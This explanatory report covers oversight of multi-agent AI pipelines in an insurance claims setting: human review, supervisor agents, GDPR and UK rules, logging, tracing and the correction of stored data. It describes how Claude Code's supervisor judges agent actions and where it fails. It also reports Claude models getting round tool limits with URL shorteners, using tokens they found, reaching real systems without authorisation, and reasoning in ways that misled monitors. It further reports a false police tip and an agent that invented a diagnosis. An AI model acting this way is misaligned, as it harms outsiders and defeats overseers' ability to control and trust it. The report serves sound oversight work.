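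People also turn the requests off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Relying on such interruptions may work for a programmer following one project, but not for a clerk responsible for a hundred claims, who cannot follow the agent's work on each one.

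Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of single requests. They may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the difference doesn't show that they catch more errors. But it fits the idea that people engage more with a proposal they can assess as a whole, which favours reviewing a claim once over giving 25 separate approvals.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, can affect even a clerk who reviews one claim a day. The AEPD warns that agents' speed and complexity can strengthen this bias, as can a lack of training or information. In the insurer's pipeline, the clerk receives a clear recommendation and matching findings from several agents, with nothing to suggest doubt.

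The insurer could have clerks record their own view before they see the recommendation. It could also mix in a few test claims with known errors, much as in the coding study, and count how many the clerks catch. This would give it a rough measure of how well the checkpoint works. The AEPD suggests partly anonymising what the reviewer sees, so that irrelevant personal details don't influence the decision.

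### Agents that supervise other agents

If people can't review all the decisions, another model can check some of them. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations may come to rely on supervisor agents, because it is unclear whether they can otherwise monitor a growing number of agents.

Claude Code's automatic check, auto mode, is close to this, although its supervisor is a language model with no tools of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

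1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file.
2. For riskier actions, the supervisor makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
3. If it would block the action, it examines the case again with written reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the agent has to find another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

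The supervisor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions.

Sub-agents need additional checks because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message in their runs, so any task looks authorised. The supervisor examines each task before the orchestrator hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It then examines the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, in case something the sub-agent read has diverted it from its task. In the insurer's pipeline, the first check could stop the orchestrator from telling the letter writer to send the full medical report.

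In the coding study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. Having clerks approve every call after such a check would add little.

The supervisor does worse on less obvious cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervisor identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, a rate that would mean about 40 false alarms a day at the insurer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, but still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

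These tests all concern dangerous actions, but wrongly refusing the knee claim involves none, because the orchestrator records the decision as it does for every other claim. A supervisor agent that reread the findings would rely on any false premise behind them, such as a wrong policy number. Supervisor agents are therefore better suited to stopping a letter from going to the wrong address than to judging whether the decision in it is correct.

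### Article 22 of the GDPR

A supervisor agent also does not count as a person taking part in a decision, which is the legal test. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the policyholder never objects.

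An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The rules are stricter for special category data, which includes the medical report that the knee claim depends on. Even where an exception applies, the insurer may base an automated decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the patient is the policyholder's adult son, the son must give this consent himself. The ICO warns that explicit consent may be hard to obtain for agentic systems unless people have a genuine choice. The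 insurer could let patients choose between a quick automated decision and a slower one by a clerk.

Without consent or such a law, a person has to decide, and a signature alone is not enough. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local-government technology office, cites EU guidance that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture.

This undermines the 15-hour plan, because Article 22 makes no exception for decisions in a person's favour, and a 30-second payment approval is probably too brief to count as a decision on the claim. If a clerk spent five minutes on each of the 400 claims instead, the work would take about 33 hours, more than twice as long as planned but less than the 56 hours needed to approve every tool call.

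### When a sub-agent's score decides and a clerk signs

Suppose the insurer adds a risk scorer, a sub-agent that rates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent from 0 to 100. The orchestrator proposes refusing any claim that scores above 80, and a clerk signs the refusal letter. It is not obvious whether the score or the letter counts as the decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, dealt with a similar question. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

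The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not explain it because it lacked the information.

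The ruling suggests that, in the insurer's case, a score can count as the decision even if a clerk acts on it afterwards. The Court looked at how much the bank relied on the score and did not ask how carefully an employee had read the application.

On the other hand, the ruling concerned three separate parties. A single insurer holds both the score and the claim and can explain both, so the gap the Court wanted to close does not exist there. If the clerk signs without looking, the refusal already falls under Article 22, and nobody needs to treat the score as a separate decision. If an outside company runs the risk scorer and keeps its method secret, the case is much closer to SCHUFA's.

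If a clerk reads each file properly but almost always follows the score, the decision counts as human on the narrow reading but as automated on the broad one. The broad reading fits the Court's emphasis on effects, but the ruling does not settle which reading applies to an internal score. The insurer would be safer to assume that Article 22 applies when clerks rely heavily on the score.

The insurer can measure how much clerks rely on the score. Suppose 200 claims score above 80, and clerks who see the score pay two of them. The insurer then gives the same files to other clerks who don't see the score. If they pay 30, the score has probably changed the outcome of 28 claims. If they pay three, the score mostly matches what clerks would have decided anyway. A low rate of disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the clerks are careless, although regulators have long been wary of it. Data Protection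 Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relayed advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

The same question applies to other sub-agents. If clerks refuse every claim that the policy reader flags as excluded, the flag determines the result just as a score would.

### The UK rules since 2026

An insurer that also sells policies in the UK faces different rules there. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right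 of challenge with safeguards".

A UK insurer can now usually automate its decision on a claim for a lost suitcase if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. An insurer in the EU would first need to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

The difference is much smaller for the knee claim. *Rights of the data subject*, the UK GDPR chapter that contains the new articles, prohibits solely automated significant decisions based even partly on special category data, with two exceptions. The first applies when the decision is based entirely on data that the person explicitly agreed to let the insurer use. The second applies when a contract or law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The more permissive rules therefore do little to help an insurer that decides medical claims.

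Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and the extent of profiling is relevant to whether there is. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts to produce a risk score. Producing the score is profiling, and basing a premium on it without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision.

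The details may still change, because ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's guidance is a draft from March 2026, and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A separate call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November and will feed into a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

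### What makes a review meaningful

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) and the AEPD's guidelines largely agree that a reviewer needs authority, information, time and competence.

A clerk with authority can pay a claim that the pipeline proposes to refuse. The AEPD also asks whether the organisation puts pressure on the reviewer. If managers count every disagreement with the pipeline as a delay, the clerk has formal authority but cannot use it in practice.

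The clerk also needs the information the decision was based on, and sometimes information the pipeline did not use. For the knee claim, the clerk might need to call the hospital about an unclear date. The AEPD adds that reviewers should know the system's limits, such as a tendency to misread older policies.

Reviewers need time and competence. A clerk who reviews 100 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to review a claim for a routine operation, but not a refusal that depends on whether the illness began before the policy did. Competence means that the clerk understands both the policy terms and the pipeline well enough to disagree with its decisions.

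The ICO's draft requires this involvement for every decision, so checking a sample is not enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, so handling complaints or reading the records afterwards does not meet the requirement. Designing the pipeline or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part.

For decisions that greatly affect people, the AEPD suggests that two people check the result. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. The gain will be smaller if the second person can see that the first has already approved the result.

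### Whether a clerk can judge steps nobody watched

A few well-placed checkpoints may well be enough, because the agents can harm the policyholder's claim only through a small number of actions, such as recording a refusal or sending a letter. A person who controls those actions does not need to watch the rest of the run, just as managers often approve work without having seen how their staff did it.

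But a manager can ask an employee how they reached a result, and usually knows which employees make mistakes. The clerk has only a summary. If the records checker searched for a mistyped policy number and reports no earlier claims, even an experienced clerk with full authority and ten minutes to review the case has no reason to doubt that result. In an ICO example of meaningful involvement, a personnel manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. The manager can read that data directly, and so has a better basis for disagreeing than a clerk who reads a summary written by the system under review.

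This objection holds for summaries, but the insurer can show the clerk more than a summary. Next to each finding, the screen could display the search the agent ran, the number of results and the relevant passage from the policy or medical report. The wrong policy number would then appear beside the one on the claim.

For refusals, the clerk could even review every step. At 20 seconds per call, reading all 25 tool calls takes a little over eight minutes, so 60 refusals a day would take about eight hours. This is a better use of time than approving the same calls one by one, because the clerk knows the outcome and can look for the step that led to it. The steps shown to the clerk should leave out personal data irrelevant to the decision, or one more person will learn about the antidepressant.

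A checkpoint at the end of a run cannot undo what the agents have already done. If the policy reader has sent information about the patient's medication to an outside search service, the clerk cannot take it back by rejecting the letter. Limits on data and permissions have to prevent that kind of harm.

Checkpoints can also be unfair to the people who staff them. The AEPD warns that organisations may be tempted to blame the supervisor for failures caused by the system's design. It says that reviewers need clearly assigned and limited responsibility, and that their role cannot replace the controller's own diligence. For example, if a clerk made a mistake because the screen showed only "no earlier claims", the insurer should fix the screen before disciplining the clerk.

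## What the logs must record to explain a run

Suppose the patient in the knee claim is the policyholder's adult son. The insurer pays for the operation and writes to the policyholder, his mother, that his history of depression does not affect the claim. The son complains. He has never had depression, takes the antidepressant for chronic pain, and had not told his mother about it. A claims manager has to find out where the diagnosis came from and why the letter went to the mother. The agents stopped running weeks ago, so the manager can work only from what the insurer recorded at the time.

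### From the complaint to the fields

Each question the manager has to answer calls for a field in the log.

| Question about the letter | Field | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the run? | User | The claims handler |
| Which agent sent the letter? | Agent instance | The letter writer in run 8841 |
| Which earlier step led to it? | Parent step | The search for an address |
| What allowed the agent to send it? | Permission used | A token for one letter on this policy |
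| What had the agent read? | Data read | The claim, two sets of findings, the contact record |
| What was the letter for? | Purpose | To report the decision |
| Who received it? | Recipient | The policyholder |
| Did it go out? | Outcome | The mail system accepted it |
| Which software was running? | Versions | The model, prompt and email tool in use that day |

The logs need separate fields for the user and the agent. If the pipeline uses delegated tokens, the gateway that checks them can fill in both fields, as South explains.

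The log must also record what the software did, which may differ from what the agent appeared to request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude models used URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. A log that holds only the short address doesn't show which site received the request, so the recipient field should contain the final address.

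The permission field should also identify the token used for each request. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes another case from the same report, in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. An entry that reads only "request succeeded" would look normal, but identifying the token would show that the agent's own organisation never issued it.

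The log should also record refused calls. If the letter writer tried to open the medical report and the database refused, the manager has a sign that something went wrong before the letter went out. The recorded purpose should come from the insurer's list of tasks, because an agent that has strayed from its task may also describe that task wrongly. Without the recorded versions, the manager can't tell whether last week's change to the letter writer's prompt caused the problem or fixed it.

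### A sample trace

A trace links the records of one run. Each step has an identifier and also carries the identifier of its parent, the step that led to it. A shortened trace of this claim might look like this:

| Step | Parent | Who acted | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | handler-17 | Started the run | Orchestrator started |
| 2 | 1 | orchestrator-8841 | Read the claim and the medical report | Two documents returned |
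| 3 | 2 | orchestrator-8841 | Spawned the records checker with the whole claim | Sub-agent started |
| 4 | 3 | records-checker-8841 | Searched past claims | No earlier payment |
| 5 | 2 | orchestrator-8841 | Spawned the policy reader with the whole claim | Sub-agent started |
| 6 | 5 | policy-reader-8841 | Searched policy documents for "exclusion depression" | No exclusion found |
| 7 | 4 and 6 | orchestrator-8841 | Spawned the letter writer with the claim and both findings | Sub-agent started |
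| 8 | 7 | letter-writer-8841 | Looked up the contact for policy 4471 | The mother's address |
| 9 | 8 | letter-writer-8841 | Sent the letter | Mail system accepted it |

Step 7 has two parents because the orchestrator waited for both findings. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software, allows only one parent per step and stores other causes as separate links. A screen that shows only parents would omit one of the two branches.

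Behind each row is a fuller record. For step 9, it could contain:

```json
{
  "run": "8841",
  "step": 9,
  "parents": [8],
  "time": "2026-12-05T11:04:12Z",
  "user": "handler-17",
  "agent": "letter-writer-8841",
  "action": "send_email",
  "permission": "token-5f2c: one letter, policy 4471",
  "purpose": "report-decision",
  "data_read": ["claim-8841", "findings-4", "findings-6", "contact-4471"],
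  "content": "letter-8841",
  "recipient": "contact-4471.email",
  "outcome": "accepted",
  "versions": {"model": "m-2026-11", "prompt": "letter-12", "tool": "mail-3.1"}
}
```

The record points to the documents instead of copying them, so it doesn't add another copy of the son's medical details.

The manager can now work backwards from the letter. At step 8, the letter writer looked up the policy's contact, and the only one listed is the mother. The lookup tool worked as designed. The fault is that the insurer sends every letter about a policy to the policyholder, even if the patient is another adult, so other families probably have the same problem.

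The diagnosis, by contrast, must have come from the policy reader, which searched for "depression" at step 6 although the word appears nowhere in the claim or the medical report. None of the agents exceeded its permissions, so a security log that records only violations would be empty.

### Data lineage

A trace follows the steps of a run. Data lineage follows a piece of data: where it came from, what changed it and where it went next. The lineage of the diagnosis is:

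1. The hospital's report states that the patient takes an antidepressant.
2. The policy reader writes "history of depression, no exclusion" in its findings.
3. The orchestrator copies the findings into the letter writer's prompt.
4. The letter writer puts the diagnosis in the letter.

With only the log of actions, the manager would know that the letter writer had read four items before it sent the letter, but not which of them contained the diagnosis. The lineage shows that the diagnosis came from the policy reader's findings and was inferred rather than quoted. The manager can also use the lineage to trace where else those findings went. If the policy reader saved them to a shared notes file, the manager can see that correcting the letter leaves a false diagnosis in the notes.

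When ordinary code moves the data, software can record its lineage exactly. But once a model has read all four items, lineage has the same weakness as information-flow tracking, because any of the four could be the source of a sentence in the letter. Giving each agent fewer fields therefore also makes a later investigation easier.

The insurer can get more precise lineage by having each sub-agent attach to each finding the passage it cites as support. Code can then check that the passage appears in the document, but not whether it supports the finding. A reviewer who saw the finding "history of depression" next to the passage "takes an antidepressant" would have a fair chance of noticing the unsupported inference.

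### Hash chains and their limits

An investigation can end in compensation or dismissal, so somebody at the insurer may have a motive to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. The chain follows this rule:

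h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is log entry i, h(i−1) is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry, and h(i) is the new fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so h(9) depends on all nine entries. If someone changes the address in entry 8, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprints will find that h(8) and every later one differ from the stored values.

However, a person who controls the whole log could change entry 8 and recalculate all the fingerprints after it. To detect this, the insurer can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. If someone rewrites older entries, the chain will no longer match the auditor's copy, although entries from the current hour can still be changed undetected. The auditor's copy also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

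A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without recalculating a long chain. It combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. In a day with 10,000 entries, the auditor would need only 14 other fingerprints to confirm that an entry belongs to the tree.

Neither method proves that the software recorded every event or that the entries are true. If the email tool has a second route that skips the log, a letter sent to the mother that way leaves no entry, and the chain is still valid. The chain is also valid if a faulty tool sends the letter to the mother but records the son's address.

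The insurer needs other controls for those problems. The gateway can write a log entry before it carries out a call, and refuse the call if it cannot write one. Staff can also compare the pipeline's log with records from systems that the agents don't control. If the mail server sent 401 letters and the log contains only 400, staff can look for the one that wasn't logged.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

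A complete log can still be hard to interpret, because the step that caused a failure may come long before anyone could see the problem. Researchers have tried using language models to find that step, a task called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success.

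The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. Models found the agent more accurately when they received the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they went through the log one entry at a time. *TRAIL* (2025), by Deshpande and colleagues, tested how well models could find and classify the errors in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the location and the type of error correctly.

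Later work in 2025 improved on this by considering whether changing a step would have changed the outcome. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues had a model suggest a correction to a step and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. On logs from the same collection, this method identified the step that caused the failure in 47.5% of cases for automatically generated systems and 29.3% for hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the earlier method. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on runs in which the researchers had planted errors or replayed corrected steps, and reported results up to 18% better than much larger general models.

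Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so accuracy is probably higher now. But a method that is right about half the time is better for giving an investigator a shortlist than for deciding which agent was at fault. The son's complaint also fits the task poorly because it has two separate causes. The policy reader invented the diagnosis, but no agent chose to send letters about adult patients to the policyholder. A search for one agent at fault would miss the problem with the letters, which may affect far more people.

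The manager can test a suspected cause by running part of the pipeline again with one thing changed. Anthropic used this method, which it calls resampling, to investigate incidents in its own security tests. It restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence the model had been given, and observed whether it acted differently. For the letter, the insurer could run the letter writer 20 times with the original findings and 20 times with the diagnosis removed from them. If the diagnosis appears in 18 letters from the first group and none from the second, the findings are almost certainly the source. The email tool must be replaced with a dummy so that no test letters are sent. The test also requires the exact text the model received and the same model version, which is another reason to record both.

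### Why a model's own account is not enough

Asking the letter writer why it mentioned depression, or reading the reasoning it wrote at the time, would be quicker but may not reveal the cause. A model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can leave out what influenced the action or give a reason that played no part in it. A summary written afterwards is even less reliable, since the model may no longer have the relevant material in its context. The surrounding software's record of the call it carried out doesn't depend on what the model writes about that call.

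In four incidents during Anthropic's security tests, for example, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems, although the exercise instructions said there was no internet access. In July 2026 the company reported three of these incidents and said Claude appeared to have believed the systems were part of a simulation. It drew this conclusion because Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September, after the resampling tests and other analysis, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

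The same problem can affect automatic checks. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the incident that worried the company most. The model's reasoning had led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed.

Written reasoning is still useful as a lead. The policy reader's reasoning might include "takes an antidepressant, so probably depression", which would send the manager straight to step 6. The log should label such text as written by the model and keep it separate from the entries the software made, so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

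### The Philadelphia tip

Good records help only if someone reads them. In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

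Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that it was in the company's own test logs. The police learned of the tip when the company contacted them on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

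The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and 72 of those days passed before Anthropic noticed. Both organisations had a record of the event the whole time, but there was no check to pick out one form submission from an enormous number of ordinary steps.

Anthropic had already found that such searches can miss relevant transcripts. After the security incidents, it searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. The search missed a group of transcripts in which models also had internet access, including one from a January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

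It was hard to know which transcripts to search because the tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A log field copied from the intended settings would have wrongly listed those runs as offline. The log needs to record the connections that the software observed.

Alerts during a run reveal problems sooner than searching the logs afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the Philadelphia case, the company built further tools that, in tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. This is encouraging, but the designers already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic also turned off live internet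 access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

The insurer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it sends 400 letters a day, and one in 2,000, or one every five days, reveals health details to the wrong person. A clerk who reads four random letters a day would find one about every 500 days. Code that compares the recipient with the patient on every letter, and holds those that mention another adult's health, could catch the error before the letter goes out. The check needs structured fields for the patient and the recipient, so the insurer has to plan its alerts when it designs its log.

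An outsider may also need access to the records. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, examine the transcripts of its security incidents and interview employees. If the son doesn't trust the insurer's explanation, a regulator or court may want the trace, and the claims manager's summary won't replace it.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. The Act sets out detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems it doesn't require parent steps, data lineage or hash chains, so a log could satisfy the Act and still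 leave the manager unable to explain the letter.

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An insurer that builds a pipeline for its own use is both.

| Party | What it must do | How long it must keep logs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs under its control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
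| Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

The insurer's duty is limited to logs "under its control". If a supplier hosts the sub-agents, keeps their records and sends the insurer only their final messages, the duty covers only those messages. The insurer should secure access to the rest in its contract with the supplier. Insurers and other financial institutions that must meet EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

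The claims pipeline may not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but deciding whether an existing policy covers an operation is arguably neither. If the insurer added a sub-agent that used past claims to set next year's premium, the pipeline would be much more likely to fall under the Act.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU institutions agreed the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. In the UK, the ICO also asked about logging in its recent call for evidence on agents.

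Six months may be too short. One of Anthropic's security incidents took place in January 2026, and the company found the relevant transcripts in August. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had them. The son might also complain late if his mother doesn't mention the letter until a family visit. The insurer could keep the short step records for longer than the prompts and medical documents they point to, although the step records are personal data too.

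## Finding, correcting and deleting personal data after a run

The son whose diagnosis the policy reader invented asks the insurer for a copy of everything it holds about him, then for a correction of "history of depression", and finally for the deletion of whatever it doesn't need. The GDPR gives him the right to make each request, and the insurer normally has one month to respond. The AEPD says that using agents should not weaken these rights, and that organisations must design both the agents' memory and the logs to support them.

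### Where the data remains

The agents in run 8841 have stopped, but copies of the son's data remain in at least six places.

| Place | What it holds about the son | Why it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | The claim, the medical report and draft letters | File names contain the run number but not his name |
| Persistent memory | A note: "history of depression, no exclusion" | Later runs may have used it to write new notes |
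| Search index | A numerical version of the note | An entry marked as deleted may still be in the file |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls and findings | The insurer needs them to explain the letter |
| Outside services | Search queries, and prompts sent to the model's supplier | Each company has its own records and deadlines |
| Conclusions | The diagnosis, and any score or decision based on it | They may not mention the data they came from |

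The search index stores each note as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning and lets agents find it by topic. Some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave it in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that such embeddings can still be turned back into text.

### The request for a copy

A search for the son's name will miss much of this, because the claim is filed under his mother's policy and the agents call him "the patient" in their notes. The ICO warns that complex information flows could make it increasingly difficult to identify what an agentic system holds about one person. The insurer will find more if it starts from the claim number, looks up the runs that handled the claim, and follows each trace to the files and notes.

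Asking an agent what it remembers, or checking its memory page, can miss personal data. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika through conversations with fictional users who had 83 personal attributes. It compared each product's memory page with what the product revealed when asked about one attribute at a time. On average, the specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page, and 19 points more than a general question about what the assistant remembered. These are consumer products, but an insurer that exported only its agents' visible memory could leave out just as much.

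The insurer also needs to check the copy before sending it, because the logs contain the mother's details and the claims handler's prompts. The AEPD points out that employees may have a right of access to prompts they wrote. It adds that outside companies may hold personal data in their own logs or their agents' memories. The insurer's contracts should therefore require them to search both.

### How one false statement becomes a premise for others

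The ICO uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for false but plausible information that an agent generates and then spreads through databases, tools or other agents. In the son's case, it could happen like this:

1. The policy reader saves "history of depression" to a shared notes file.
2. In January, the son claims for physiotherapy. The orchestrator reads the note and tells the risk scorer that he has a long-term mental health condition.
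3. The risk scorer raises his score, and the orchestrator saves a new note: "elevated risk, see medical history".
4. In March, another agent finds both notes and treats them as two sources that agree.

After the first step, each agent does something fairly reasonable with the information it has. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which agents treat agreement among themselves as evidence that a claim is correct. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures how an error changes from one agent to the next, and allows for it to fade as well as get worse. An agent that went back to the hospital's report in January would probably have stopped this error.

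### The request for a correction

The hospital's report was correct, so the source record needs no correction. The insurer has to find the first false statement, the policy reader's finding, and everything that agents derived from it. If it corrects only the first note, the note about elevated risk will remain, and a search for "depression" won't find it.

The same problem arises when a source really was wrong and is corrected. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems by correcting a source and checking the summaries, stored results and procedures derived from it. On one of two benchmarks, agents could still access between 76.5% and 88.9% of the affected items.

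The proposed remedy is to withdraw all the derived items at once, rebuild what can be rebuilt from valid sources, and return only the items that pass a check. The method left no outdated item in use, but it restored only 45.1% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other. It also needs a complete record of what was derived from what, which many pipelines don't keep.

A correction may not require withdrawing everything. A note that the operation took place in March may come from the same findings as the false diagnosis and still be true. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that using a language model's own record of dependencies repaired 97% to 100% of the wrong memories and left 44% to 45% of the derived items alone. The insurer can be this selective when it corrects data, but less so when it deletes data, because a true note can still reveal what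 the son wanted removed.

In the log, however, the insurer should leave the entry for the policy reader's finding unchanged and add a correction that points to it. The entry accurately records what the policy reader reported, even though the finding was false, and overwriting it would break the hash chain and hide the mistake. The insurer should also make sure that agents can't use old logs as memory.

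People outside the pipeline, including the mother, have also received the false diagnosis. The GDPR generally requires the insurer to tell them about any correction. But a letter explaining that her son takes the drug for chronic pain would disclose even more, so the insurer should ask him what it may write.

### The request for deletion

The right to deletion has exceptions. The insurer may keep data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. These exceptions probably cover the record of the payment, but the insurer has much less reason to keep an invented diagnosis in its agents' memory.

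Deleting the original text often leaves copies. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted made-up codes in conversations, had the system summarise them, and then deleted only the original text. They could still recover the codes in about 20% of cases, the same as when they deleted nothing. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries as well brought this to zero. An illness may be harder to search for than a code, because a summary can describe it in many different words.

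Memory software can create a new copy of data while deleting it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that Mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the text of a deleted memory into a history file. In a small trial, the researchers deleted every memory that matched the topics to be forgotten. No remaining memory mentioned the three planted secrets, but all three were still in Mem0's files.

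Asking an agent to forget something rarely works. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 135 such requests to each of six memory systems running on up to three models. No system passed more than 1.5% of them. To pass, a system had to forget the item, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated facts and still learn similar new ones. That standard is strict, but several systems have no way to act on a request at all, and one simply stores it as another message. LangMem, by contrast, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a street address. Requests to replace a fact worked better. The systems on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but attempts to extract the old value usually succeeded.

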